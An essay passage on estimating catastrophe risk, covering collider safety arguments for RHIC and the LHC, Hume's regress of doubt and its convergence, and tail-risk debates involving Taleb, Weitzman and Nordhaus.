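When RHIC had been running for about five years, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that its safety case had overlooked the observation selection effect described in the previous section. Observers can only look back on a history in which they survived. This mainly weakens the argument about the vacuum. Astronomers could see if strangelets had destroyed other planets or stars, but a change in the vacuum would travel at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it reached them.

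Tegmark and Bostrom replaced the flawed step with their argument from the Earth's late formation, which limits such catastrophes to about one in a billion years. They then took from the Brookhaven review the claim that nature would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Dividing the first rate by 1,000 gave a yearly accelerator risk of at most 10⁻¹².

Kent thought this correction was mistaken. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (Kent, 2005), he argued that if catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet that forms late is as likely to survive for a given time as one that forms early. We could then infer nothing about the rate from the Earth's formation date, unless the catastrophe could also ruin a region before any planet formed there. A change in the vacuum could do that, so his objection is weaker for the vacuum than for strangelets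 or black holes. He also pointed out that under the Brookhaven review's most cautious assumptions, the factor of 1,000 falls to 10.

This dispute is better evidence about P(not A) than retraction rates in medicine, because it concerns the same kind of argument. Experts missed a flaw in a published safety case for years and then disagreed about how to repair it. But the dispute is only one example, and finding the flaw gave nobody a new reason to think that RHIC was dangerous.

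### Adding independent arguments

A second argument can shrink the argument-failure term, though no argument can remove it completely. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues describe the analysis of black-hole risk from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle collider at CERN, as a good example of this approach.

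The case for the LHC's safety had already changed several times, as Johnson (2017) recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999, physicists said no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions that make gravity stronger at very short distances. CERN responded in its 2003 safety report that any such black hole would evaporate. In 2004, a leading theorist questioned whether black holes evaporate, and CERN commissioned a new analysis.

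Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already put the Earth through the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Earth's survival suggested that the LHC was safe, but a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the planet, while a slow one from the LHC might stay inside it. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, addressed this difference with a three-layered argument.

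1. A black hole this small should evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes evaporate, and other physicists have reached the same result in several ways, although no experiment had confirmed it.
2. If black holes don't evaporate, most of those made in collisions should carry an electric charge. The charge would slow them down, so the ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived for billions of years. This layer fails only if black holes can lose their charge quickly without evaporating.
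3. If they are both stable and neutral, the danger depends on how far the extra-strong gravity reaches. If it reaches less than about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole would need longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left. If it reaches more than about 15 ångströms, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs, which are small, dense stars that astronomers know to be over a billion years old.

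The two ranges in the third layer overlap, so together they cover every case. According to an earlier article by Johnson, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the observational evidence in that layer rested on eight white dwarfs. The analysis also has to be repeated for more powerful machines, as Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

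The layers add less confidence if they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose three arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. But suppose they all need the same assumption to be true, and it has a 0.1% chance of being false. Then the chance that all three are wrong is at least one in a thousand, and adding a fourth argument that needs the same assumption could not bring it below that. The programmers in the previous section had the same problem when they wrote separate versions of a program but made similar mistakes.

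A connection between layers can also help. Giddings and Mangano point out that a black hole would lose its charge through quantum effects much like those that would make it evaporate. Whatever prevented evaporation would therefore probably also keep the black hole charged, so the second layer would hold. The connection between the second and third layers is less helpful, because both assume that cosmic rays can make the same black holes as the LHC. Kent noticed a similar overlap in the case for RHIC, where the limits based on the Moon and the stars also relied on theory and might be wrong if the theory was.

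Giddings and Mangano chose the worst case wherever they were uncertain. This protects against errors in the numbers, but not against a wrong theory or a mistake that nobody has noticed. Their black-hole analysis also shared an author, Mangano, with the CERN safety review that relied on it, and four of the review's five authors worked in CERN's theory division. Ord and colleagues suggest having a second team try to prove that the experiment is dangerous, with the two teams criticising each other's work in turn. Kent wrote his 2000 paper on RHIC in that spirit.

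Later research raised a possibility that the three layers did not address. Measurements of the Higgs boson, a particle discovered at the LHC, suggest that the vacuum may be unstable in the long run. *Higgs boson cosmology* (2015) describes calculations in which a tiny black hole triggers vacuum decay as the black hole evaporates. If this is right, evaporation, which was supposed to make black holes harmless, could make them dangerous.

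The paper offers the reassurance that cosmic rays have collided at higher energies than the LHC's without destroying the vacuum. *Bounds on extra dimensions from micro black holes* (Mack and McNees, 2018) even uses the vacuum's survival to rule out some theories of extra dimensions, since under those theories cosmic rays would have made many black holes capable of destroying it. But nobody could have observed anything except survival, as Tegmark and Bostrom objected in 2005. For this danger, the reassurance also needs something like their argument from the Earth's late formation.

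### If the argument is wrong, how likely is disaster?

P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound, is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. To illustrate how low it would have to be, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the risk of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety case had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and wanted more work on the question before anyone treated the safety report as final.

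A physicist could reply that 0.15% is far too high, because a mistake in a safety argument removes a reason for confidence without making the machine more dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues made this point about RHIC, writing that the assumptions that would invalidate their astronomical limits would not make dangerous strangelets more likely. A disaster would still require four separate conditions, each of which experts considered unlikely.

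On this view, P(X|not A) should be close to the probability a well-informed person would have assigned to the disaster without the argument. That probability could be very low, but it would depend on general knowledge of physics, which a flaw in the theory might also affect. So the reply is a good reason to choose a smaller number, but it doesn't determine how small.

Even if such a small and uncertain term counts against a collider, it need not count against every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, so keeping hold of it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two expected losses cancel out. A collider is different because physicists have described ways in which running it might cause a disaster, and leaving it switched off would avoid them. *Big Bang,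 Low Bar* (2023) discusses the related worry that, if tiny probabilities matter, a claim of a large enough disaster could prohibit almost any action.

This answer works for someone comparing the expected losses of two options, but not for someone who must keep the total probability of catastrophe below a fixed limit, because equal risks do not cancel under such a rule. If it were strict enough, dropping the pencil and holding it would both exceed the limit. To avoid this, the rule would have to apply to the risk an action adds, or to particular ways the action could cause a catastrophe. Kent took the second approach. He thought that careful work could greatly reduce the risk from specific mechanisms, and that it was too early to worry about bringing life to a halt before anyone had identified real cases where that would happen.

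Ord and colleagues also accept that their own paper might be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is mistaken and the reported figure of one in a billion should stand. The remaining 10% still matters:

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷.

The reader should then put the risk at about one in ten million, 100 times the reported figure. Someone could also doubt the 90%, and then doubt their reasons for doubting it, which begins the regress of confidence.

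## If every estimate can be doubted, does the doubting end?

If every step in the regress of confidence lowered a reader's confidence in an estimate, an endless series of steps might leave none. Every estimate of a catastrophe's probability would then be worthless.

### Hume's argument

The best-known version of this problem is in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), in the section *Of scepticism with regard to reason*. Hume argued that people can make mistakes even when applying the infallible rules of addition. An accountant who adds up a long column should therefore consider how often such sums have come out right before, which makes the total probable rather than certain. But the accountant may misjudge that record, and Hume thought that reason requires a further doubt to allow for this. The estimate behind that doubt is fallible too, and so on without end.

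Hume held that each doubt weakens the original belief at least slightly, even when checking the belief supports it, and that nothing finite can be reduced forever without disappearing. The result would be "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

He didn't think this happens to anyone. In his view, nature makes people form judgements just as it makes them breathe, and after one or two rounds the reasoning becomes too strained to affect what they believe. This may explain why people stop doubting, but it doesn't show that they are right to stop.

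In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage raised a related worry about probabilities of probabilities. A forecaster might say there is an 80% chance that the right probability of rain is 30%. Savage thought that anyone who allowed such second-order probabilities would have to allow third-order ones, and then an endless hierarchy. He found the hierarchy hard to interpret and thought it would make the theory less realistic. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher later made a similar objection. He argued that if all you have is a 0.9 probability that there is a 0.9 probability that the probability of a claim is 0.9, and so on for ever, you know effectively nothing about the claim.

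In *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities* (2011), Peijnenburg and Atkinson reply to all three that such a hierarchy can still give the original claim a definite probability.

### The missing term

*Till at last there remain nothing* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2020), their later paper on Hume, illustrates the reply with an example. Maurice, a mathematician, adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. Let A be the claim that his total is right, B the claim that his calculating is reliable, and C the claim that his assessment of his own calculating is reliable. The series continues in the same way. Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of being true if the next one is true.

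On the usual reading of Hume, Maurice should multiply the probabilities. His credence in A is 0.9 if he is sure of B, 0.81 if he doubts B but is sure of C, and 0.729 with one more level of doubt. It falls to about 0.35 after ten levels and 0.005 after fifty, and tends to zero.

This result should look suspicious. As the Hume scholar David Owen pointed out, someone who gives A a probability of zero is certain that A is false. Maurice would have begun with modest doubts about his arithmetic and ended up certain that the total is not 500,500.

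The multiplication is wrong because it counts only the cases in which B is true. Maurice might get the right total even if he calculates unreliably, for instance by making two mistakes that cancel out. The total-probability formula from the previous section adds the term P(A|not B) P(not B) to cover those cases.

Write *a* for P(A|B), the chance that a claim is true if the next one up is true, and *b* for P(A|not B), the chance that it is true if the next one up is false. Suppose that *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.5 at every level. If Maurice is sure of B, his credence in A is 0.9. If he doubts B but is sure of C, his credence in B is 0.9, and his credence in A is

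(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86.

With one more level of doubt, his credence in B falls to 0.86, and his credence in A to (0.9 × 0.86) + (0.5 × 0.14) = 0.844. Another level lowers his credence in A to about 0.838. The reductions are 0.04, 0.016 and 0.0064, each 0.4 times the one before, so infinitely many of them add up to a finite amount. His credence in A approaches 5/6, or about 0.833.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *p*ₙ be the credence in A after *n* levels, and *p*₀ the credence in the last claim in the series. Each level applies the same rule:

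*p*ₙ₊₁ = *ap*ₙ + *b*(1 − *p*ₙ) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*ₙ.

Applying it *n* times gives

*p*ₙ = *b*[1 + (*a* − *b*) + (*a* − *b*)² + … + (*a* − *b*)ⁿ⁻¹] + (*a* − *b*)ⁿ*p*₀.

If *a* − *b* lies between 0 and 1, its powers shrink towards zero, and the last term disappears. The series in the square brackets adds up to 1/(1 − *a* + *b*), so the limit is

*b* / (1 − *a* + *b*).

The starting credence *p*₀ has dropped out. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, named their book after this effect. They tabulate a case in which *a* is 0.99 and *b* is 0.04:

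| Claims between the first and the last | Credence in the first if the last is certainly true | If the last is certainly false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 91.4% | 34.5% |
| 50 | 81.4% | 74.2% |
| 100 | 80.1% | 79.6% |
| No end | 80% | 80% |

The last claim matters a great deal in a short series, but its effect shrinks to almost nothing as the series gets longer. A person can therefore have a definite credence without basing it on a final certainty.

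Philosophers missed this for a long time. Clarence Irving Lewis argued in 1929 that nothing can be probable unless something is certain, because otherwise an endless product of fractions would shrink to zero. Bertrand Russell made the same mistake in 1948. Hans Reichenbach pointed out the missing term to Russell in a letter the next year, and Russell conceded within weeks. Lewis doubted that the extra term would help and challenged Reichenbach to prove that such a series could converge to anything but zero. Reichenbach died in 1953 without doing so, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg offer their examples as the answer.

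They also work through Rescher's case, for which he gave only one of the two numbers, *a* = 0.9. If *b* is 0.3, the probability settles at exactly 3/4.

Further doubt can even raise a credence. Suppose *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.3, and Maurice starts out thinking B is as likely to be true as false. His credence in A is then 0.55 at the first level, 0.575 at the second, and 0.6 in the limit.

The philosopher Keith Lehrer, who also examined Hume's argument, reached a similar conclusion by averaging. Suppose one method puts a risk at 1% and another puts it at 3%. An assessor can weight each figure by the probability that its method is the right one. If the assessor has two ways of choosing the weights, one giving 80:20 and the other 40:60, the averages are 1.4% and 2.2%, and the assessor must then weight those. If the same two sets of weights are used in every round, the gap between the figures shrinks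 by 60% each time, and they converge on about 1.7%. The result always lies between the original estimates, so averaging cannot correct for a danger that every method leaves out.

### When the regress does not settle, or settles where Hume said

If *b* is zero and *a* is below 1, the second term vanishes and the credence falls to zero, as in the multiplication. This calculation is right for a bet that pays only if every horse in a long list wins. It applies to Maurice only if an unreliable calculator can never get the right answer.

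If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, each claim is true exactly when the next one is, and the formula gives 0/0. In a finite series, the credence in the first claim then equals the credence in the last. An endless series has no last claim, so nothing determines the credence in the first.

The regress can also fail to settle when *a* and *b* change from level to level, if *a* approaches 1 and *b* approaches 0 fast enough (roughly, faster than 1/*n* at level *n*). In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, changing the credence in the last claim always changes the credence in the first by half as much, however long the series. The credence in the first claim could end up anywhere from 37.5% to 87.5%, depending on the credence in the last.

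A safety argument would behave like this only if each review were much more reliable than the one it checked, without limit. That seems unlikely, since people usually know less about the reliability of their higher-level judgements. Millican (2018) similarly argues in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* that people are better at concrete problems they have practised than at abstract reflection on their own competence.

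Millican also offers a more charitable reading of Hume's "nothing". Hume often measured evidence by subtracting the unfavourable cases from the favourable ones and dividing by the total. On that scale, zero means evenly balanced evidence, or a modern probability of 50%. Endless doubt would then leave Maurice with no opinion about his total, and Owen's problem would disappear.

The formula gives a limit of 50% exactly when *b* = 1 − *a*. For example, if *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, the credence falls from 0.9 to 0.82 to 0.756, and approaches 0.5. The probability that a yes-or-no message is correct falls in the same way when each person who passes it on has a 10% chance of reversing it. Millican suggests that Hume may have had a chain of testimony like this in mind, but notes that Hume gave no argument for treating repeated checks the same way.

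### Whether anyone must keep doubting

Some Hume scholars object to testing his argument with arithmetic. Owen and Don Garrett read him as describing how a belief loses force as the reflection behind it grows longer, until it is no longer a belief, rather than as calculating a probability. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that Hume wrote about probabilities and their continual decrease, so probability theory is a natural way to test his argument. Owen and Garrett may be right about what Hume meant, but a risk threshold is a number, so someone trying to meet one needs to know how repeated doubt changes the estimated probability, regardless of how it affects their conviction.

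Millican raises a different objection, that reason does not require anyone to start the regress. He imagines solving a quadratic equation, with $1,000 to lose if his answer is wrong. He has solved 95% of such equations correctly, so insurance against a mistake is worth $50 to him. This gives him a good reason to consider his own reliability as well as the equation.

He would have reason to go up another level only if he had evidence about that level. Suppose he had often estimated his reliability before and later learned that the estimates were always three percentage points too high. He should then lower 95% to 92%, which makes the insurance worth $80, but he would still have no reason to change his answer to the equation. At the next level he would need a record of how well he had corrected such estimates, and almost nobody has one. Millican sees nothing to gain from going on without new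 information.

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid had earlier objected that a check that comes out well should strengthen a belief. If Millican rechecked his records and found he had been right 97% of the time, he should be more confident in his solution, even though the second count was also fallible.

Other scholars side with Hume. Ted Morris argues that assessing one's judgement once and then refusing to assess that assessment would be dogmatic, unless one had some reason to think the first assessment infallible. Henry Allison agrees that a fully responsible reasoner has no principled point at which to stop.

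Millican's objection counts against Hume's claim that every level must lower the estimate, because a person with no evidence about a level can't say which way it should move the estimate. But a cautious assessor might treat the lack of a record as a reason for doubt. The convergence result makes this dispute less important in some cases. For Maurice, all the levels after the third lower his credence by only about one percentage point in total, so his final credence is nearly the same whether he stops there because he has run out of evidence or continues forever.

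### A safety argument doubted without end

The calculation below applies Atkinson and Peijnenburg's formula to the illustrative collider figures from the previous section. They themselves do not apply it to catastrophes. The chance of catastrophe is one in a billion if the safety argument is sound and one in a thousand if it is not. A is now the claim that the argument is sound, B the claim that the experts checked it reliably, and C the claim that the reader is right to trust those experts.

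Suppose *a* is 0.999 at every level. A reader who has no doubt about B then gives the argument a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound and puts the risk at about one in a million, as before. The effect of further doubt on this figure depends on *b*. An argument without a reliable check is as likely to be sound as not if *b* is 0.5, and almost always flawed if *b* is 0.01.

| Levels of doubt | Risk per million if *b* = 0.5 | Risk per million if *b* = 0.01 |
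|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 61 |
| No end | 2.0 | 91 |

When *b* is 0.5, endless doubt only doubles the estimated risk, to about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and most of the increase comes in the first few levels. When *b* is 0.01, it raises the estimate about 90-fold, to 9 × 10⁻⁵, but each new level adds only about one in a million at first, so it is hard to tell early on how large the total will become. Someone who stopped after three levels would get a figure about 30 times too low, and coming within 10% of the limit would take more than 200 levels. The advice to stop once further doubts make little difference is therefore safe only for someone who already knows that *b* is not small.

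The pattern is simple. In the limit, the chance that the argument is unsound is

(1 − *a*) / (1 − *a* + *b*).

The first level of doubt gives a chance of 1 − *a*. Endless doubt multiplies that chance by 1/(1 − *a* + *b*), which is about 1/*b* when *a* is close to 1 and *b* is much larger than 1 − *a*.

But the risk can't rise without limit. Even if the reader lost all confidence in the argument, as Hume feared, the probability of catastrophe would be one in a thousand, which is its probability if the argument is unsound.

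Real reviews differ, so using the same *a* and *b* at every level is only a convenience. But P(A) is an average of the first level's two numbers, so it must lie between them whatever the numbers at higher levels. If the first level's numbers are 0.999 and 0.5, the risk is between one in a million and one in 2,000. That range is too wide to settle whether the machine meets a limit of, for example, one in 100,000. If *a* were 0.999 and *b* were 0.5 at every level, the risk would be comfortably below that limit. If *b* were 0.01 instead, the risk would be nine times the limit. The risk equals the limit when *b* is about 0.1.

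### Who supplies the two numbers?

The regress of confidence therefore does not establish premise 1, that nobody can confirm a risk is below a limit. A credence can survive endless doubt and still be below the limit, but only if someone can justify the values of *a* and *b*.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg say that such numbers come from observation and experiment. Their example is a trait that bacteria inherit. A biologist can count how often a bacterium has the trait when its mother had it, and how often when its mother did not. The biologist can use these two frequencies, *a* and *b*, to calculate the chance that a particular bacterium has the trait, without tracing its ancestry back to a first ancestor.

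For safety arguments, *a* is the share of reliably checked arguments that are sound, and *b* is the share of badly checked arguments that are sound anyway. Retraction rates and known errors give some rough evidence about *a*, though mostly from other kinds of research. Measuring *b* would require a collection of badly checked arguments and an independent way of telling which of them were sound. Running a machine without an accident wouldn't show that its safety argument was sound, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. For example, the Brookhaven collider ran for years without destroying the Earth, even though its safety case had a flaw.

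The problem is worse at higher levels, where *a* and *b* describe how reliably people judge reviewers, and then how reliably they judge their own judgements of reviewers. Millican expected to find no records at all at these levels, so using the same numbers at every level is an assumption.

Anyone can also question *a* and *b* themselves. Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept this and treat each questioned number as the start of a further series, which turns the single line of claims into a network. They show that the influence of distant claims also fades in a network, but the network needs even more numbers of the same kind. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification*, a reply to their work, accepts that infinitely many conditional probabilities could justify a credence. It sees no conflict with foundationalism, the view that all justification rests on something that needs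 no further support, because *a* and *b* can be the foundation. Atkinson and Peijnenburg are wary of a merely verbal dispute over that label. Whether or not the label applies, the reliability of the final figure depends on the numbers used to calculate it.

A settled credence isn't certainty either. In an earlier paper, *Probability All The Way Up (Or No Probability At All)*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2005) argue that probability never becomes certainty unless the data logically exclude every alternative. A limit on risk doesn't require certainty, but it does require a figure that other people have reason to accept. Two careful reviewers could read the same collider report, agree on everything except *b*, and arrive at estimates of two in a million and 91 in a million. Someone who thought each reviewer equally likely to be right would put the risk at about 46 in a million, and nearly all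 of that figure would come from the higher estimate.

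## Does doubt about an estimate make the danger larger?

Suppose an assessor can't tell which of three models of a dangerous machine is right. She gives a 90% probability to a model that puts the yearly risk of catastrophe at one in a million, 9% to one that puts it at one in 10,000, and 1% to one that puts it at one in 100. She can truthfully say that she is 90% confident that the risk is below one in 100,000. But if she weights each figure by the probability of its model, the mean is

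(0.9 × 10⁻⁶) + (0.09 × 10⁻⁴) + (0.01 × 10⁻²) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴,

or about 110 in a million. That is 11 times the limit, and 91% of it comes from a model that she thinks is almost certainly wrong.

### The mean or the confidence level

If the limit is one in 100,000, the machine passes a rule that requires 90% confidence but fails one that uses the mean.

Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means are misleading for risks like this. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step by which an out-of-control AI might permanently disempower humanity. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% probability of catastrophe. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which drew one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the results. A single very low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers elsewhere can't make up for it because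 no probability exceeds 100%. Just over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates's headline figure of about 1.6% is the geometric mean of the simulated risks, which is an average on a logarithmic scale.

Bates borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander to explain the problem with using an ordinary mean. If God tossed a coin and made 10 billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails, the mean number of civilisations would be 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

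The example doesn't carry over to a risk threshold, because it averages numbers of civilisations, while the assessor is averaging probabilities. Suppose someone picks one of 100 bags at random and draws a ball from it. In 90 of the bags one ball in a million is red, in nine it is one in 10,000, and in the last it is one in 100. Over a million draws, with a new choice of bag each time, about 110 balls will be red. A person who will die if the ball is red therefore faces a risk of about 110 in a million. In standard decision theory, that is the figure to use when deciding how much to pay to avoid the draw.

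The geometric mean of the assessor's figures is only 1.7 in a million. If her most optimistic model gave one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the geometric mean would fall about 250,000-fold, although the number of red balls would fall by less than 1%. Similarly, Bates's simulations leave the ordinary mean roughly unchanged, because drawing the answers independently can't change the average of their product. The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from using a different kind of average. Bates accepts that the expected value of preventing a catastrophe is more relevant to decisions than the catastrophe's probability.

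The mean does leave out useful information, though. Precautions that suit a risk of one in 100 might be wasteful at one in a million, so finding out which model is right could be worth a lot. The spread also matters over long periods. A machine with a known yearly risk of 110 in a million would have about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within 1,000 years. For the assessor's machine, the chance is only about 2%, because the most pessimistic model has a 1% probability of being right and so can never add more than 1 percentage point to the total.

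The right rule depends on what the limit means. On the chance reading, "90% confident" describes how sure the assessor is that the machine's physical risk is below the limit. On the credence reading, her probability of a catastrophe next year is the mean.

The mean is the better figure for deciding whether to expose people to the machine, because a confidence level ignores how high the risk could be in the remaining 10% of cases. If the most pessimistic model made a catastrophe certain, the assessor would still be 90% confident that the risk was below the limit, although the mean would be about 1%. She would need to be more than 99.9999% confident to guarantee a mean below one in a million from a confidence level alone. But the mean is almost proportional to the 1% she gave the pessimistic model, which may be little more than a guess. Reporting both figures would make this dependence easier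 to see.

### When doubt raises the mean

Doubt about an estimate sometimes raises the mean risk. Suppose the estimate is one in a million. If the true risk is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 in a million, the mean is still one in a million. But people usually express doubt about small risks in multiples. If the true risk is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower than the estimate, the mean is about five in a million, because the higher figure is nine in a million above the estimate while the lower one is only 0.9 in a million below it.

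Doubt about how widely something varies has the same effect. Suppose a river's yearly peak follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, and a flood wall stands 6 metres, or four standard deviations, above the average peak. The chance of a flood in any year is then about 32 in a million. Now suppose the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8 metres. The chance of a flood is 0.3 in a million for the smaller value and 429 in a million for the larger, which gives an average of about 215 in a million. Taleb (2012), in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, uses these standard deviations to show that a possible 20% error in either direction makes such an event about seven times as likely.

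The 20% is also an estimate, with an error of its own. Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, model these errors in errors. They start with a normal distribution and multiply its standard deviation by either 1 + ε or 1 − ε, with equal probability. They then do the same for the error in that error, and so on. After *n* layers there are 2ⁿ branches, each with its own standard deviation, and the chance of an extreme event is the average of its chances across the branches.

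With a 10% error at each of five layers, the final standard deviation is between 0.59 and 1.61 times the original. The effect on extreme events is much larger:

| Distance above the mean, in original standard deviations | Chance with no doubt | Chance with five layers of doubt | Times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 270 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 24,000 | 146 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 120 billion | 10¹² |

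(Two table captions are swapped in the preprint, so these ratios appear under a 1% error. Recalculation confirms that they belong under a 10% error.) With a 1% error at each layer, the event at five standard deviations would be only about 16% more likely.

Even after the trillionfold increase, the event's probability is still below one in 100 billion. The increase at five standard deviations matters more for a threshold, because it raises an event's probability from well below one in a million to about 42 in a million.

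If the error is the same at every layer, each layer multiplies the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by 1 + ε², so the variance grows without limit. Taleb and Cirillo point out that this happens even with an error of 0.00001%. With an error that small, though, doubling the variance would take about 70 trillion layers.

Unlimited variance does not make any particular disaster certain either. With a 10% error at each layer, an increase followed by a decrease leaves the standard deviation 1% smaller. After a huge number of layers, the standard deviation is therefore close to zero on almost every branch and enormous on a few. The chance of an event originally five standard deviations away peaks at a little over 1% after roughly 300 layers, then falls back towards zero.

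If the errors shrink fast enough from layer to layer, the variance settles at a finite value, much as repeated doubt did in the previous section. When the first error is 20% and each later one is nine-tenths of the one before, infinitely many layers raise the variance by only 23%. But they more than triple the fourth moment, which averages the fourth power of the deviations and so depends heavily on extreme events.

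Taleb does not object to stopping after a few layers, as long as the analyst states that this is an assumption. The analyst should also check that each layer adds a new doubt. If an engineer calculated the standard deviation from past forecast errors, adding a layer for forecast error would count the same doubt twice.

### Does a 1% error turn zero into 1%?

Taleb and Cirillo also make the much stronger claim that if someone estimates an event's probability as zero, with a symmetric error of 1%, the true probability must be at least 1%. If this were right, nobody whose estimates had a 1% error could show that a risk was below one in a million, and premise 1 would follow immediately.

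But a "1% error" could add at most 1 percentage point to the probability, whatever the phrase means. If it means one percentage point, the true value lies between 0 and 1%, because a probability can't be negative. If it means 1% of the estimate, it adds nothing, because the estimate is zero. If it means a 1% chance that the estimate is completely wrong, it adds only an argument-failure term, which could be far below one in a million. Taleb had earlier claimed only that estimation error makes the probability greater than zero, which is much easier to defend.

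### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Taleb and Cirillo's layers involve no data, but Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that no finite amount of data can remove the problem completely. He considered a society that doesn't know how widely its future consumption might vary and has to estimate this from a limited number of observations.

Suppose the natural logarithm of future consumption, measured as a multiple of today's, follows a normal distribution with a known mean and an unknown standard deviation. Averaging over the possible standard deviations gives Student's t-distribution, which has "fat tails", meaning that the probability of extreme values falls off much more slowly than under a normal distribution. With ten observations, an outcome at least five estimated standard deviations below the mean is over 900 times likelier than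 under a normal distribution. With 100 observations, it is only about four times likelier.

More data therefore soon removes most of the effect on the probability of a given disaster. The difficulty comes from how much the society values avoiding the very worst outcomes. In the standard utility function that Weitzman starts from, an extra unit of consumption is worth *C*^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much when consumption has halved.

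This value equals e^(−η*Y*), which grows exponentially as *Y* falls, while the tail of the t-distribution shrinks only as a power of *Y*. Suppose that power is 10. When *Y* goes from −20 to −40, the probability density falls about a thousandfold, but the value of an extra unit rises about 2 × 10¹⁷-fold. The average over all outcomes is therefore infinite. More observations increase the power, but the average stays infinite because exponential growth eventually outpaces any power. The society should apparently be willing to pay without limit for a small guaranteed increase in future consumption. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

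The theorem is about the value of preventing disasters, though, not their probability. The chance that consumption will fall below 1% of today's level is still a definite number, and it may be below a risk threshold. All outcomes below that level count as the same event, so the possibility of ever worse outcomes can't raise the probability without limit.

### Putting a limit on the loss

The infinity comes from outcomes that are hard to take literally. When *Y* is −20, consumption is about two billionths of today's level, and everyone would have starved long before it fell that far. Weitzman therefore put a floor under consumption, based on how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. If η is 2 and the implied value of survival is 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and an extra unit there is worth about 10,000 times as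 much as it is today. If the value is 1,000 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 0.1%, and an extra unit is worth about a million times as much. The floor makes the total finite, but the total still depends heavily on the value of survival, which nobody knows well.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), the economist William Nordhaus concluded that the theorem applies less widely than Weitzman suggested, because its conditions do not hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) gives the example of an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the original utility function, the world should pay even if the chance of an impact were 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

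He also shows that fat tails alone do not produce the infinity. If the probability of very low consumption falls off as a power *k*, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only when risk aversion is at least *k* + 1. He estimated *k* at about 2.3 to 4.5 from records of severe economic declines, mostly in 1950–2007. If *k* is 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. But these records are weak evidence about a catastrophe that affects every country at once, because they describe countries that survived, often with the help of trade and aid from elsewhere.

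Another way to remove the infinity is to cut off the distribution. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to derive an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already accepted that no society would pay an infinite amount, but he objected that the answer then depends on exactly how the analyst thins or cuts off the tail. Even a firm limit on warming would leave the damage from that warming uncertain.

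The two economists also disagreed about what to do when studies conflict. From each of 22 studies, Weitzman took the level of warming that had only a 5% chance of being exceeded, and these levels averaged about 7°C. Nordhaus objected that independent studies contain more information together than separately, so a combined estimate should be more precise than one from a typical study. Weitzman answered that most of the studies used different models and were not repeated measurements from the same one. If Weitzman is right, the disagreement among the studies is a reason to keep the range of estimates wide.

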